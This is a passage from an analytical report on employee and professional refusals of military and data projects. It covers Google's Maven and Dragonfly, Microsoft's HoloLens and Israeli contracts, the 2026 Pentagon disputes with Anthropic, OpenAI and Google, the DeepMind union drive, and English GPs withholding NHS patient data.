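One member of the Maven team thinks the refusal slowed the project, and considers the delay a disaster. After an American drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, he wrote that they would have lived if Google's resistance had not held back AI for drone video. Kraus reports the claim but notes that the wider effect of such software on civilian deaths is unclear, since faster targeting can also lead commanders to order more strikes. The delay is hard to detect, because Maven spread to more than 60 sites in 2018, the year of the protests, and the military had Google's algorithms throughout. If Google's exit delayed the project, it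 was probably by months rather than years.

When colleagues said that someone else would build the system, Kim answered that a refusal at one company would encourage workers elsewhere to refuse too. Workers at Microsoft and Amazon did protest against military and police contracts later in 2018 and in 2019, but their employers kept the contracts.

### What else was pushing Google

Greene spoke of a backlash without distinguishing staff criticism from press criticism. Reporters had shown that the contract was larger than she had said and that Google saw it as a step towards JEDI. Kim thought that exposing these false statements hurt management as much as anything else the campaign did.

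The outside pressure depended partly on the staff, however. Employees were the sources for much of the coverage, and the academics wrote in support of the employees' letter. Without dissent inside Google, the public might have learned of the contract much later or not at all.

Google could also afford to leave Maven. Its parent company took in more than $110 billion in 2017, compared with $15 million from the project. Further Pentagon work was potentially worth far more, but Google could decline to renew the contract and still hope to win some of that work.

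### How long Google's restraint lasted

Google's pledge on weapons lasted six years and eight months. In February 2025, the company removed the passage headed "AI applications we will not pursue" (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025, *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*). In the new text, Google promised "appropriate human oversight" and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights (SiliconANGLE, 2025), but it named no use of AI that it would refuse outright.

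Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, defended the change in a post linked to Google's *Responsible AI* report. They pointed to global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead. Fortune (2025) noted that the change came weeks after Pichai attended President Trump's inauguration.

Google had started returning to military work before then. In 2021, it agreed to supply cloud services to the Israeli government, and in December 2022 it won a place on a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion, shared with Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. Poulson also found a small contract to sell AI for processing aerial images to the Pentagon and the Army National Guard, which seems similar to Maven. By 2026, Google had agreed to let the Pentagon use its models on classified networks for any lawful purpose.

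The employees got Google to leave one contract for good and to adopt a rule about the rest, but Google later dropped the rule. Dropping it would have been harder if it had been written into a customer contract or a union agreement, because Google would have needed the other party's consent.

### Dragonfly, Google's search engine for China

In August 2018, The Intercept revealed that Google was developing Dragonfly, a search app for China that would hide results the government had banned. About 1,400 employees signed a letter asking for more openness and a role in ethical review. Jack Poulson, then a senior scientist at Google and later the researcher who traced the Maven contracts, resigned over what he called a "forfeiture of our values" (quoted in Abdalla). In November, hundreds of employees publicly called on Google to cancel the project.

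Google's privacy staff, a smaller group, may have done more damage to Dragonfly. They normally reviewed new products, and they complained that the project's managers had withheld information from them. According to The Intercept, Dragonfly's engineers then lost access to a store of Chinese search queries that they had been using to work out which results to block. Google moved many of the engineers to other work. In July 2019, a Google executive told a Senate committee that the company had terminated Dragonfly.

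Human-rights groups and politicians from both American parties, including Vice-President Mike Pence, also attacked the plan. Google still needed Beijing's permission to launch too, so the staff cannot take all the credit. But their campaign achieved a more complete result than the Maven campaign, because nobody else could build a Google search engine. Chinese users already had censored search from local companies, so Google's withdrawal left no gap for another supplier to fill. Google appears not to have revived the project.

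### HoloLens, Microsoft's headset for soldiers

In November 2018, Microsoft won a contract worth about $480 million to adapt HoloLens, a headset that overlays digital images on the wearer's view, for the US Army. The Army wanted to make soldiers more lethal by helping them detect and engage enemies first. In February 2019, dozens of employees signed a letter demanding that Microsoft cancel the contract. Some had worked on HoloLens for architects, surgeons or game players, and they said they had not signed up to develop weapons.

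Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, rejected the demand within days, saying that the company would not withhold technology from institutions that democracies had elected to protect their freedoms. Microsoft had already told employees who objected to military work that it would help them move to other projects. This policy respects an individual's conscience, but it also turns a possible collective refusal into separate transfers.

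The Army expanded the programme in 2021 to as much as $21.9 billion over ten years. Soldiers then complained of headaches and nausea when they tested the headset, and Congress cut the money for buying it. In February 2025, Microsoft announced that Anduril would take over development and production. The faults in the product explain this handover much better than the 2019 staff protest does.

### Project Nimbus and the 2024 dismissals

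In 2021, Google and Amazon jointly won Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to provide cloud computing and AI to Israeli government bodies, including the military. Workers at both companies published a letter against it that October, and some later organised the No Tech for Apartheid campaign.

On 16 April 2024, protesters occupied Google offices in New York and in Sunnyvale, California. Police arrested nine, and within days Google had dismissed 28 employees, according to the World Socialist Web Site (2024), which supported the protesters. Campaigners put the number of dismissals at about 50 by the following week. Google said it had dismissed people for disrupting the workplace, and the contract continued.

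An employer can punish a sit-in more easily than a refusal to write code, because it can cite blocked offices instead of beliefs. Nimbus was also a much harder target than Maven. Google had won the contract in open competition and defended it in public for three years. When Israeli officials awarded it, they said its terms would prevent the companies from shutting down services in response to a boycott. Even if Google had left, the Israeli government would still have had Amazon as a supplier.

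### Microsoft and the Israeli intelligence unit

Microsoft employees began petitioning against the company's Israeli contracts in May 2024. A year later, Microsoft said its review had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. It dismissed several of the protesters and did not change the contracts.

On 6 August 2025, the Guardian, with the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew site Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence agency, was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft ordered a new review nine days later. In late August, protesters camped at its headquarters and entered the office of its president, Brad Smith, and Microsoft dismissed four more employees. On 25 September, Smith announced that the company had disabled some cloud storage and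 AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. He said Microsoft did not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians, and that its review had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's report.

The timing suggests that the press influenced Microsoft more than the protests did. Fifteen months of protest had not changed the contracts, but Microsoft acted seven weeks after the newspaper published specific facts pointing to a breach of the company's terms of service. Smith credited the reporting but not the protesters.

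Employees still had a part in it. The reporters drew on leaked Microsoft documents and sources inside the company, so some staff probably helped more by disclosing information than others did by protesting. The campaign had also made it harder for Microsoft to treat the story as a minor compliance matter. It is unclear whether the company would have acted on the same evidence without any protest.

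The effect was narrow. Microsoft kept its other work for the Israeli military, including cybersecurity. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved its data out of Microsoft's European data centre within days of the first article and planned to use Amazon instead.

### What the successes had in common

The table sets these cases beside the 2018 boycott of KAIST over autonomous weapons.

| Case | Stage when protest began | What the institution gave up by agreeing | Result |
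|---|---|---|---|
| Maven | Pilot with a fixed end date | $15 million contract and some hope of larger ones | Google left; others continued |
| KAIST | Centre had just opened | Little, if it had planned no such weapons | Promise given; centre stayed open |
| Dragonfly | Prototype, not yet launched | A possible return to the Chinese market | Project ended |
| HoloLens | Signed contract | $480 million, later up to $21.9 billion | Contract continued |
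| Nimbus | Signed contract, long in operation | Its share of $1.2 billion, and perhaps a breach of contract | Contract continued; about 50 dismissed |
| Microsoft and Unit 8200 | Services in daily use | Part of one customer's business | Some services disabled |

Institutions gave in when they had little to lose. Google could let a pilot expire and shelve an unfinished app, but cancelling HoloLens or Nimbus would have meant breaking a large government contract. The number of protesters mattered much less. KAIST responded to 56 researchers within days, while Google ignored a far larger campaign over Nimbus.

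In the Maven, Dragonfly and Unit 8200 cases, documents or insiders had also contradicted what management said or believed. Executives could dismiss a moral disagreement as opinion, but they could not do the same with a leaked email about the price of a contract. Dragonfly's opponents could also cite Google's privacy procedures, and Microsoft's opponents could cite its terms of service, so each group was asking the company to follow a rule it had already accepted.

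Six well-known cases cannot settle the question, but they suggest that timing matters a good deal. Opponents of Nimbus held their largest protest three years after the contract was awarded, and by then their demand was much more expensive to meet than the Maven organisers' had been.

### How employers responded afterwards

Google removed many of the tools that the Maven campaign had relied on. Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven, told the journalist Beatrice Nolan (2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*) that the company had closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, and that organising there is now harder. In 2019, Google also told staff to avoid disruptive political arguments at work and cut its weekly company-wide meetings to one a month. It may have had other reasons for some of these changes, such as leaks and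 quarrels among employees. But news of Maven had spread through the lists and the social network, and employees had confronted Brin and Greene at the meetings.

Google's treatment of protesters also changed. In 2018, it invited all its employees to discuss Maven, and in 2024 it began dismissing people the day after the Nimbus sit-ins. Laura Nolan also blamed the staff's loss of influence on layoffs, cost-cutting and managers' belief that AI may replace engineers.

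A group that wants to repeat the Maven campaign therefore cannot count on organizing through its employer's systems. Before the employer signs the contract, the group needs a list of members and a way to reach them outside those systems.

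## Refusing to build at the frontier labs in 2026

Maven was a separate project with its own contract, which Google could let expire. In 2026 the Pentagon wanted a broader right to use the frontier labs' general-purpose models for "any lawful purpose". Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused as a company, and the Pentagon declared it a risk to the military's supply chain. Hundreds of Google employees then asked the company to refuse too, but Google signed.

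### Anthropic's refusal and the Pentagon's response

Claude was already part of some military systems when the dispute began. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national-security customers but still prohibited two uses, "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026, Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, ordered officials to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Events then moved fast, according to the account of a later court opinion in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026):

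- **24 February:** Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him three days to accept the new wording.
- **26 February:** Anthropic refused.
- **3 March:** Hegseth formally determined that Claude "presents a significant supply chain risk".
- **6 March:** The Pentagon's chief information officer ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days.

The designation stops defence contractors from using Claude on their Pentagon work, MeriTalk reported. A lawyer for Anthropic told the appeals court that the government normally reserves such labels for companies from hostile countries, and that if Claude did not meet the Pentagon's needs, the Pentagon could simply not buy it (Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026)).

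The government argued that Anthropic's continuing ability to influence its models was a security risk. A commander who relies on Claude would have reason to worry about a supplier that objects to some lawful missions. And voters can remove the officials who choose those missions, but not the executives of an AI company. Anthropic argued that current models were too unreliable to control weapons without human oversight. It also warned that AI could assemble scattered personal data into a full picture of anyone's life.

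Anthropic's management made the decision, so this was not a collective refusal by staff. But it gave employees at other labs two specific limits they could ask their own companies to keep.

### Where the court cases stand

The Pentagon issued two designations under different laws, so Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts (Anthropic, 2026). So far it has won one case and lost the other.

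| | First designation | Second designation |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A defence procurement statute | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Court | Federal district court in northern California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Early order | Judge blocked it on 26 March | Court left it in force on 8 April |
| Decision | Unlawful, 27 August | Lawful by 2–1, 25 September |
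| Next step | Government appeal likely | Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

In California, Judge Rita Lin held that the Pentagon had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights. She noted that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with the company after the designation, which she thought inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage (Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026)). The government told the appeals court that her decision did not affect the second designation, because the two designations rest on different statutes (MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026)).

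The D.C. Circuit majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that keeping Claude in its systems was a national-security risk. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that he had skipped the notice Congress required (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The court had not answered by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

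The second designation therefore remains in force as of early December 2026. The computer industry's trade association, CCIA, warned in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision widens the range of conduct that can make a company a supply-chain risk. Unless the full court overturns the decision, an American company that rejects a Pentagon contract term risks losing all its defence business, not just that contract.

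### OpenAI's contract and the terms it changed

While Anthropic was holding out, hundreds of employees at Google and dozens at OpenAI signed a joint letter asking both companies to refuse the same two uses. They said the Pentagon was relying on each company's fear that the other would give in. A conditional pledge is meant to solve this problem, but the signatories only appealed to management and did not promise to stop work if their companies agreed to those uses.

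OpenAI had said publicly that it supported Anthropic's limits. Soon after Anthropic's talks collapsed, OpenAI agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes, as did Elon Musk's company xAI. The journalist Beatrice Nolan reported that OpenAI employees protested, some customers boycotted ChatGPT and at least one senior employee resigned. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and said the company would renegotiate parts of it.

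The wording that OpenAI published in early March barred the use of its models for deliberate surveillance of Americans, including surveillance based on personal data bought from brokers. The Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, could not use the models without a further change to the contract. The new terms did not add a limit on weapons.

The part about bought data goes further than a promise to obey the law, because legal experts told Nolan that the government may lawfully buy commercial data about Americans and feed it into an AI system, which can amount to mass surveillance. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, thought OpenAI's contract seemed to guarantee that the government would not use the models for certain kinds of domestic surveillance. He added that OpenAI had published only part of the contract, and that other clauses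 might weaken the guarantee. The word "deliberate" also leaves room for argument about incidental surveillance.

The staff protest probably contributed to these changes, but nobody can separate its effect from that of the boycott. OpenAI had also just endorsed the limits it seemed to be abandoning, which made the criticism hard to dismiss. The protesters won better terms, but OpenAI kept the contract.

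### Google's contract and the April letter

Google was negotiating its own agreement for classified work that spring. On 27 April, Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) reported that hundreds of its AI researchers had signed a letter to Sundar Pichai asking him to refuse the work. The signatories wrote that AI systems "can centralize power" and "do make mistakes". Nearly 600 people had signed when news of the likely deal leaked. Google signed the contract before the end of the month.

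By early May the letter had about 1,000 signatures, according to a DeepMind researcher who spoke to Nolan anonymously. That is roughly 0.5% of Google's current staff, while about 5% of full-time staff signed the Maven letter, when the company was much smaller. The comparison is a little unfair, because the researcher said Google had never told staff that it was negotiating the contract or had signed it. Some employees had not heard of the letter.

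The reported terms favour the government:

- The Pentagon may use Gemini, Google's family of general-purpose models, on classified networks for any lawful purpose.
- The contract says the technology "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Experts told Nolan that this wording creates no enforceable obligation.
- Google has no veto over how the Pentagon uses the models.
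- Google must adjust its safety filters, which make a model decline certain requests, when the government asks.

Bullock reads Google's agreement as requiring the company to remove any technical safeguard that prevents a lawful use the government wants. He saw no such duty in the published part of OpenAI's contract. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at the Centre for the Future of Intelligence, called Google's agreement "strictly weaker" on the available evidence.

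Google told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the US military and intends to continue. Google spokeswoman Jenn Crider said in April that the company was supporting national security as one of a "broad consortium" of AI and cloud companies. She added that Google still agreed that nobody should use AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. The company could also argue that refusing the Pentagon's wording would expose it to serious legal and business risks, and Anthropic's experience supports that argument.

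The anonymous researcher accepted that models such as Gemini are too large and slow to run on a drone. He worried about the precedent, because the same terms might later apply to more capable models and would be hard to tighten by then.

### Alex Turner's attempt to stop the deal

Alex Turner, a DeepMind research scientist, spent two months trying to prevent the contract, mainly by persuading senior people. He described the attempt in July, after leaving the company (Turner, in *Why I Left Google DeepMind*).

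Turner had already objected to Google's role in supplying immigration enforcement. When the Pentagon began pressuring Anthropic, he tried to get well-known AI researchers, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, to speak out at a conference, but came away disappointed. Inside Google, he tried to make it harder for the company to sign its own contract, and he hoped that its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, would step in. Dean signed a court brief supporting Anthropic. Turner prepared carefully for a lunch with him, but said Dean did not "put his foot down" over Google's contract.

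Senior managers had meanwhile insisted that Google would not give in. In his own time, Turner wrote *A Red Line and Oversight Framework for Government AI Contracts*, a set of alternative contract terms, and had experts in military and surveillance law review it. When his messages went unanswered, he contacted the chief executive directly. Nobody at Google evaluated the framework before the company signed. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's head, said afterwards that Google's AI principles "haven't changed".

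This is one person's account, and the people Turner criticises might explain their choices differently. He addresses two of the likely objections himself: that they were saving their influence for a more important fight, and that the Pentagon would have rejected his framework even if Google had adopted it. The second objection may be true of the whole framework, but OpenAI's renegotiation suggests that the Pentagon would accept at least some limits.

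Turner had access that most employees lack, and he started well before the letter became public. But he had little to bargain with, because no group had agreed to stop working if Google ignored him. A resignation threat from someone of Dean's standing might have worried management more than another few hundred signatures, though nothing suggests that Dean considered making one.

### The resignations

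In June, a Google director resigned over the Pentagon contracts, saying management had "lost its moral compass" (Collins 2026, *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass*).

Sofia Liguori, who joined DeepMind in 2023 and worked on routing electricity through the grid more efficiently, resigned in October. Biddle reported that she had earlier refused to work for a short time, combining sick leave with holiday, starting the day after Google announced the classified contract. In her resignation letter, she urged colleagues to "stay human" and wrote that she no longer expected DeepMind's technology to benefit society overall.

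She also published DeepMind's employment contract for researchers, which forbids them from ever disparaging the company. According to Steinhorn, DeepMind is now looking to amend that clause, including for existing staff. If it does, later objectors will be able to speak more freely. The resignations have not changed the Pentagon contract.

### The union drive in London

Some staff at DeepMind's London office are trying to form a union that could bargain with management over these questions. The Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite the Union are acting for them jointly. Both unions had already applied for recognition at Google UK, but the company still had no recognised union by May 2026. The Central Arbitration Committee's *CAC Outcome* (2025) deals with that application.

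That month, CWU members at DeepMind voted 98% in favour of seeking recognition. Several headlines described this as a vote to unionise, but only CWU members had voted (Nolan, 2026, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*). The union did not say how many members took part, so the 98% is poor evidence of support across the office.

DeepMind declined to recognise the unions voluntarily on 19 May but agreed to talks through Acas, Britain's public conciliation service (CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026)). John Chadfield, the CWU's national officer for technology, said management had treated the talks as an "administrative box-ticking exercise". DeepMind said it had acted in good faith and had listened to staff who wanted a union and staff who did not.

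On 12 November, the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the government body that settles recognition disputes. WIRED saw the application and reported that it covers roughly 1,000 staff in product-focused roles, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). Steinhorn's figure of 1,200 is also her figure for the whole London office. Most likely, the union would bargain for about 1,000 of the 1,200 people there. The lower number is better for the ballot because it comes from the application.

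The committee must first decide whether the unions have enough support to hold a ballot. As of 1 December, staff expected to vote soon, but neither side had announced a date. A majority of those voting would be enough to win. The organisers hope more than half the office will vote, which would make the result harder for management to play down.

Staff want Google to withdraw from its contracts with the American and Israeli militaries and to restore its old pledge on weapons and surveillance. They also want an independent ethics body and an individual right to refuse projects on moral grounds. That right would probably be the easiest demand for Google to grant, because the company could keep its contracts and assign the work to someone else. The right would mainly help employees with moral objections, and would restrain Google only if many people with the same skills used it at once.

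Even a clear ballot win would not oblige Google to discuss any of this. Statutory recognition covers only pay, hours and holidays, and Unite the Union's *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK* asked for nothing wider. DeepMind's lawyers now make the same point. The organisers would have to win their other demands through pressure.

DeepMind's researchers may have some leverage. Steinhorn reports that the company has made no layoffs in years and worries about losing researchers, who are hard to replace. Her sources support the union, however, and have reason to sound confident. In May the CWU said its campaign would include research strikes, in which staff would stop work on core products such as Gemini. Liguori told Steinhorn that the labs "cannot afford strikes", because their models need constant maintenance, but added that she was not suggesting a strike was close.

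### Why refusal moved less than in 2018

The 2026 campaign was smaller than the one against Maven, but size probably doesn't fully explain the outcome, since small groups have won before and large ones have lost. Current and former employees, along with Google's defence of the contract, point to four other differences.

OpenAI and xAI had agreed to similar terms before Google did, and by early May the Pentagon had deals with seven AI companies, according to Semafor's *UK Google DeepMind staff vote to unionize* (2026). The Pentagon could therefore replace most of what any one company withheld. But Microsoft and Amazon were involved in Maven too, and Google still left, so the presence of competitors does not prevent a company from giving in to its staff. It mainly makes a contract easier for management to defend, as Crider did when she spoke of a consortium. The rivals may also have been imperfect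 substitutes, since Judge Lin found that the Pentagon kept seeking work with Anthropic.

Employees also say that closed mailing lists and layoffs have made organising harder, though the point about layoffs applies more to ordinary software engineers than to DeepMind researchers. Even so, nearly 600 people signed the April letter before the contract did any visible harm, and DeepMind's staff have come closer to forming a union than Google's did in 2018. After a new British law gave unions a right to enter workplaces, Google agreed in November to let another union, Prospect, recruit in its UK offices (Stan, 2026, *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*).

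Secrecy seems to have mattered more than the lost mailing lists. Google kept Maven quiet at first too, but most staff heard of it about a year before the contract was due to end, and objectors had several months to build support before Google decided whether to renew it. In 2026, most employees who learned of the negotiations did so days before Google signed, and some learned only afterwards. Employees who protested before the signing did not change the outcome, because they had too little time to organise anything stronger than a letter.

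When Google weighed up Maven in 2018, refusing meant losing one contract and perhaps some later ones. By April 2026, there was also the threat of a penalty, because the Pentagon had shut Anthropic out of its supply chain. Google had good reason to fear the same treatment, since it had more military business to protect than in 2018, including its place on the Pentagon's large cloud contract.

It is less certain how much the penalty would have hurt. When the appeals court declined to suspend the designation in April, it described Anthropic's likely loss as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm". OpenAI also reopened its contract and obtained limits on surveillance without being punished. Fear of the Pentagon may explain why Google signed, but it does not explain very well why Google accepted weaker terms than OpenAI had.

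What employees could withhold probably depended most on the product. An engineer could refuse to work on Maven and carry on with the rest of the job. Nobody at DeepMind can improve Gemini for schools and hospitals while keeping the improvement from the Pentagon, because they all use the same underlying models. The researcher who spoke to Nolan complained of this about the things he had "pushed to improve". Liguori, who had worked on electricity grids, objected by stopping all her work for a while, supporting the union drive and finally resigning. To withhold their work from the military use of Gemini, employees would have to stop working on Google's main AI product, which is far harder than declining one assignment.

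The contract may still depend on some work that only the Pentagon needs. People have to run Gemini on classified networks and change the safety filters when officials ask. If few people have the skills and security clearance for those jobs, an agreement among them could delay a particular use, which a letter from 1,000 colleagues cannot do. They would be in much the same position as the nine engineers who refused to build Google's air gap in 2018, and management could likewise get around them by finding others willing to do the work. Before relying on such a group, organisers would need to find out how many people can do these jobs and how long Google would take to clear replacements.

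## Refusing to supply data: family doctors and NHS records

English general practitioners (GPs), the family doctors of the National Health Service (NHS), can refuse more selectively than DeepMind's researchers. They can share a patient's record with the hospital treating that patient but refuse to give it to a research database, a planning team or a company training an AI model.

GPs or their representatives have resisted the use of their records in four large disputes since 2013. Ministers closed the first programme and shelved the second. NHS England, which oversees the health service, paused the AI model disputed in the third. The fourth continues, and Parliament is considering a bill that would move control of the records away from practices.

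### Why practices control the records

Most GP practices are independent businesses under contract to the NHS. The partners who run a practice act as data controller for its patients' records, as Ali (2026) explains in *Data sovereignty and stewardship*. Anyone who wants GP records for the whole of England therefore needs the agreement of more than 6,000 practices, or a law that overrides them.

Under the Health and Social Care Act 2012, the health secretary can direct a national body to collect data, and that body can then send practices a legal notice requiring them to supply it. NHS Digital was that body until it became part of NHS England in 2023. Practices must also share information that other clinicians need to treat a patient. Where no legal notice applies, they can refuse to supply data mostly for what the British Medical Association (BMA), the doctors' union and professional body,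 calls secondary uses, such as research, service planning and commercial projects.

Patients can also limit data sharing themselves, through two opt-outs. A "type 1" opt-out, registered with their practice, generally stops their record from leaving the practice for anything except their care. A national opt-out limits how other NHS bodies can use confidential information for research and planning. Patients can use both even if their doctor is happy to share, so a data programme can fail without any practice refusing.

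### What practices can refuse, and what each choice risks

| Choice | What stops | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Decline new voluntary agreements | Future projects only | Research and planning start late or with gaps |
| Forbid one use in an agreement, such as storage on a particular platform | That use | The other body may overlook the clause |
| End an existing agreement for research or planning | Data that others already rely on | Studies lose track of patients, and local teams may miss people at high risk |
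| Switch off a connection to the practice's software | One flow of data, at once | Staff have to enter information by hand and may miss some |
| Defy a legal notice | The practice's share of a national collection | The practice breaks the law |
| Stop sharing for direct care | Other clinicians' view of the record | A hospital doctor may not learn of an allergy or a drug |

The BMA has never asked for the last of these in the disputes described here. But research and planning sometimes overlap with care. An NHS team may use one dataset both to count people with diabetes and to find those who have missed a check-up, so a practice that wants to end an agreement needs to know everything that depends on it.

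Practices can act very quickly when they only have to change one software setting. In June 2024, the BMA asked them to turn off a function of GP Connect, an NHS data service, that let other services add entries to GP records. Wrigley and Coley (2024), in *BMA FAQs on GP Connect ‘Update Record’*, told members that this was "a form of collective action" but not a breach of contract. Katie Bramall, who chaired the BMA's GP committee for England until July 2026, later said that about nine in ten practices had done it within 48 hours, as Pulse, a magazine for GPs, reported. The figure is her own, and the practices were blocking additions to their records rather than refusing to share data.

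### care.data, 2013 to 2016

The first dispute was over a programme called care.data. From 2013, NHS England planned to copy coded information, such as diagnoses and prescriptions, from every practice each month and link it to hospital records for research and planning. The 2012 Act required practices to comply, although patients could object.

NHS England explained the plan in a leaflet delivered to households in January 2014. The leaflet did not mention care.data by name or include an opt-out form, and many people did not remember receiving it. Gordon Gancz, a GP in Oxford, announced that he would opt all his patients out unless they asked to take part. NHS England warned him that this would breach his contract.

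On 18 February 2014, NHS England postponed the programme for six months after the BMA, the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP) and Healthwatch England, the official patients' watchdog, called for more time to inform the public. Within days, newspapers revealed that an NHS body had earlier supplied hospital records covering 47 million patients to a society of actuaries, who used them to study insurance risks. NHS England planned trials in a few areas but never extracted any GP records. Ministers closed the programme in July 2016, on the day Fiona Caldicott, the National Data Guardian, published a review of consent and opt-outs.

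The doctors probably deserve a good deal of credit for the first delay. They had little legal power to refuse, but NHS England needed them to reassure patients, and their professional bodies would not. Their part in the closure two years later is less clear, because by then more than a million people had opted out, the privacy group medConfidential had campaigned throughout, and the actuaries' story had given the public a concrete reason for distrust.

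### The 2021 extraction

NHS Digital tried again on 12 May 2021, when it announced a programme called General Practice Data for Planning and Research. The programme would collect records from every practice in England, with names removed and identifying numbers replaced by codes, and update them daily. Collection was due to start on 1 July, and patients had until 23 June to opt out. NHS Digital also sent practices a legal notice.

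At the end of May, all 36 practices in the London borough of Tower Hamlets agreed to withhold their data anyway. Organisers emailed about 100 practices in north-east London and asked them to do the same. They said patients knew too little about the plan, and hoped refusing would give practices time to inform them. The practices were taking a legal risk, because their duty to inform patients does not clearly excuse them from obeying a notice.

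On 8 June, the government postponed the collection to 1 September. On 19 July, it dropped that date too and set conditions for going ahead. Patients who opted out late had to be able to get their data deleted, researchers had to work on the records inside a secure system, and the NHS had to run a proper information campaign. NHS Digital withdrew the legal notice. Ministers appear never to have set another start date.

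Thirty-six practices are about half of one per cent of the total, so losing their data alone would have made little difference. Their threat to refuse mattered more because other practices might have joined them. Practices had to accept the collection on an NHS computer system before it could begin, and the government would have found it awkward to take legal action against hundreds of family doctors during a pandemic.

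But others were also applying pressure in the same few weeks. The BMA and the RCGP asked for a delay. A coalition that included the patients' group Just Treatment, the Doctors' Association UK and the Conservative MP David Davis threatened to sue. More than a million people registered a national opt-out in June alone, several times the number of patients at 36 average practices. Some of them must have heard of the plan because their GPs objected, so the effects of the opt-outs and the GPs' refusal overlap.

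*Rapid Response*, a briefing by Medact, a health charity that opposes some NHS data projects, says GPs' refusals "contributed to" the postponement. That seems fair. The first delay came about a week after news of the Tower Hamlets refusal, but also within days of the legal threat, and either might have been enough to cause the delay. The conditions ministers set in July dealt mainly with opt-outs and security, which both campaigners and doctors had raised.

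### Foresight, an AI model trained on 57 million people's records

In the third dispute, the records had already left the practices. Researchers at University College London and King's College London were training Foresight, a model that predicts the next event in a patient's medical history, such as a heart attack, a hospital stay or a new diagnosis, somewhat as a chatbot predicts the next word in a sentence. NIHR Maudsley BRC (2025), a research centre that helped to develop an earlier version, announced in May 2025 that the national pilot used de-identified data from the 57 million people in England. The data and the model stayed inside a secure NHS system.

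The GP records came from a collection NHS Digital set up in 2020 for Covid-19 research. The Joint GP IT Committee, which represents the BMA and the RCGP, objected that training a general predictive model might go beyond that purpose. According to the RCGP (2025), the committee asked NHS England to pause the work and refer itself to the Information Commissioner, the data-protection regulator. Kamila Hawthorne, who chaired the RCGP, said GPs wanted to be sure nobody was using patients' data "beyond its scope". NHS England said the aim was to predict health outcomes after the pandemic more effectively, so the dispute was partly about how broadly to read "Covid-19 research".

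NHS England paused the project in 2025, and its *Foresight AI case study* still described the project as "currently paused" in July 2026. It is unclear whether NHS England has since let the training resume. The team released a preprint in August 2026, but researchers can write up earlier work during a pause.

The doctors' own effect is easier to see in this dispute than in the other three. The RCGP made its complaint public within a month of the announcement, and no mass opt-out or court case like those of 2021 preceded the pause. Privacy campaigners had also criticised Foresight, but the committee spoke for the profession that had supplied the data and could point to the purpose for which doctors had supplied it.

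Complaining about what data is used for has limits, however, because GPs could not take back data they had supplied five years earlier, and a pause does not remove what a model has already learned. A practice that objects to AI training would do better to exclude it in the data-sharing agreement before supplying the records.

### The BMA's call to withhold data in 2026

In the fourth dispute, the BMA used data to put pressure on the government over a separate issue, the GP contract. In April 2026, the government imposed a new contract that required practices to see every patient with an urgent need on the same day, however many there were. In a BMA referendum, 99% of the almost 17,000 GPs who voted had rejected it. Before the vote closed, Bramall had told members that action on data would put "a spanner in the works", according to Pulse's *BMA planning GP collective action around patient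 data sharing*.

The BMA's GP committee voted for collective action by 53% to 45%, according to Pulse's *BMA GP committee votes in favour of entering collective action*. Lind wrote in *The GP collective action that maybe isn’t* that the committee's executive had strongly advised against it.

From 1 May, the BMA asked each practice to:

- sign no new voluntary agreements to share data for secondary uses, and forward any requests to the BMA
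- send a template letter to its integrated care board (ICB), the body that plans and buys local health services, asking for a list of all the practice's data-sharing agreements and the legal basis for each
- review its existing agreements and decide which to end
- discuss the action with its patients' group.

In the letter, a practice also gave notice that it intended to stop sharing data unless a contract, professional duty or legal direction required it. In *BMA urges GPs to withhold patient data*, Tonkin (2026) explained that the BMA hoped to show how much the wider health service relied on GP records. In *GPs in England say progress made, but Government offer insufficient* (2026), the BMA also mentioned unease about Palantir and about data breaches at UK Biobank, a large medical research project. It called the action lawful and said it would not affect patient care.

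The refusal looks less disinterested because it was linked to the contract. By September, the BMA's main demand was £50 more a year for each patient, so the government could in principle end the dispute without changing anything about data. Like the trial lawyers in Washington, the practices were independent businesses withholding something while they asked for more money. But the BMA had objected to Palantir's role in the NHS well before this contract, and more money would not have addressed that objection.

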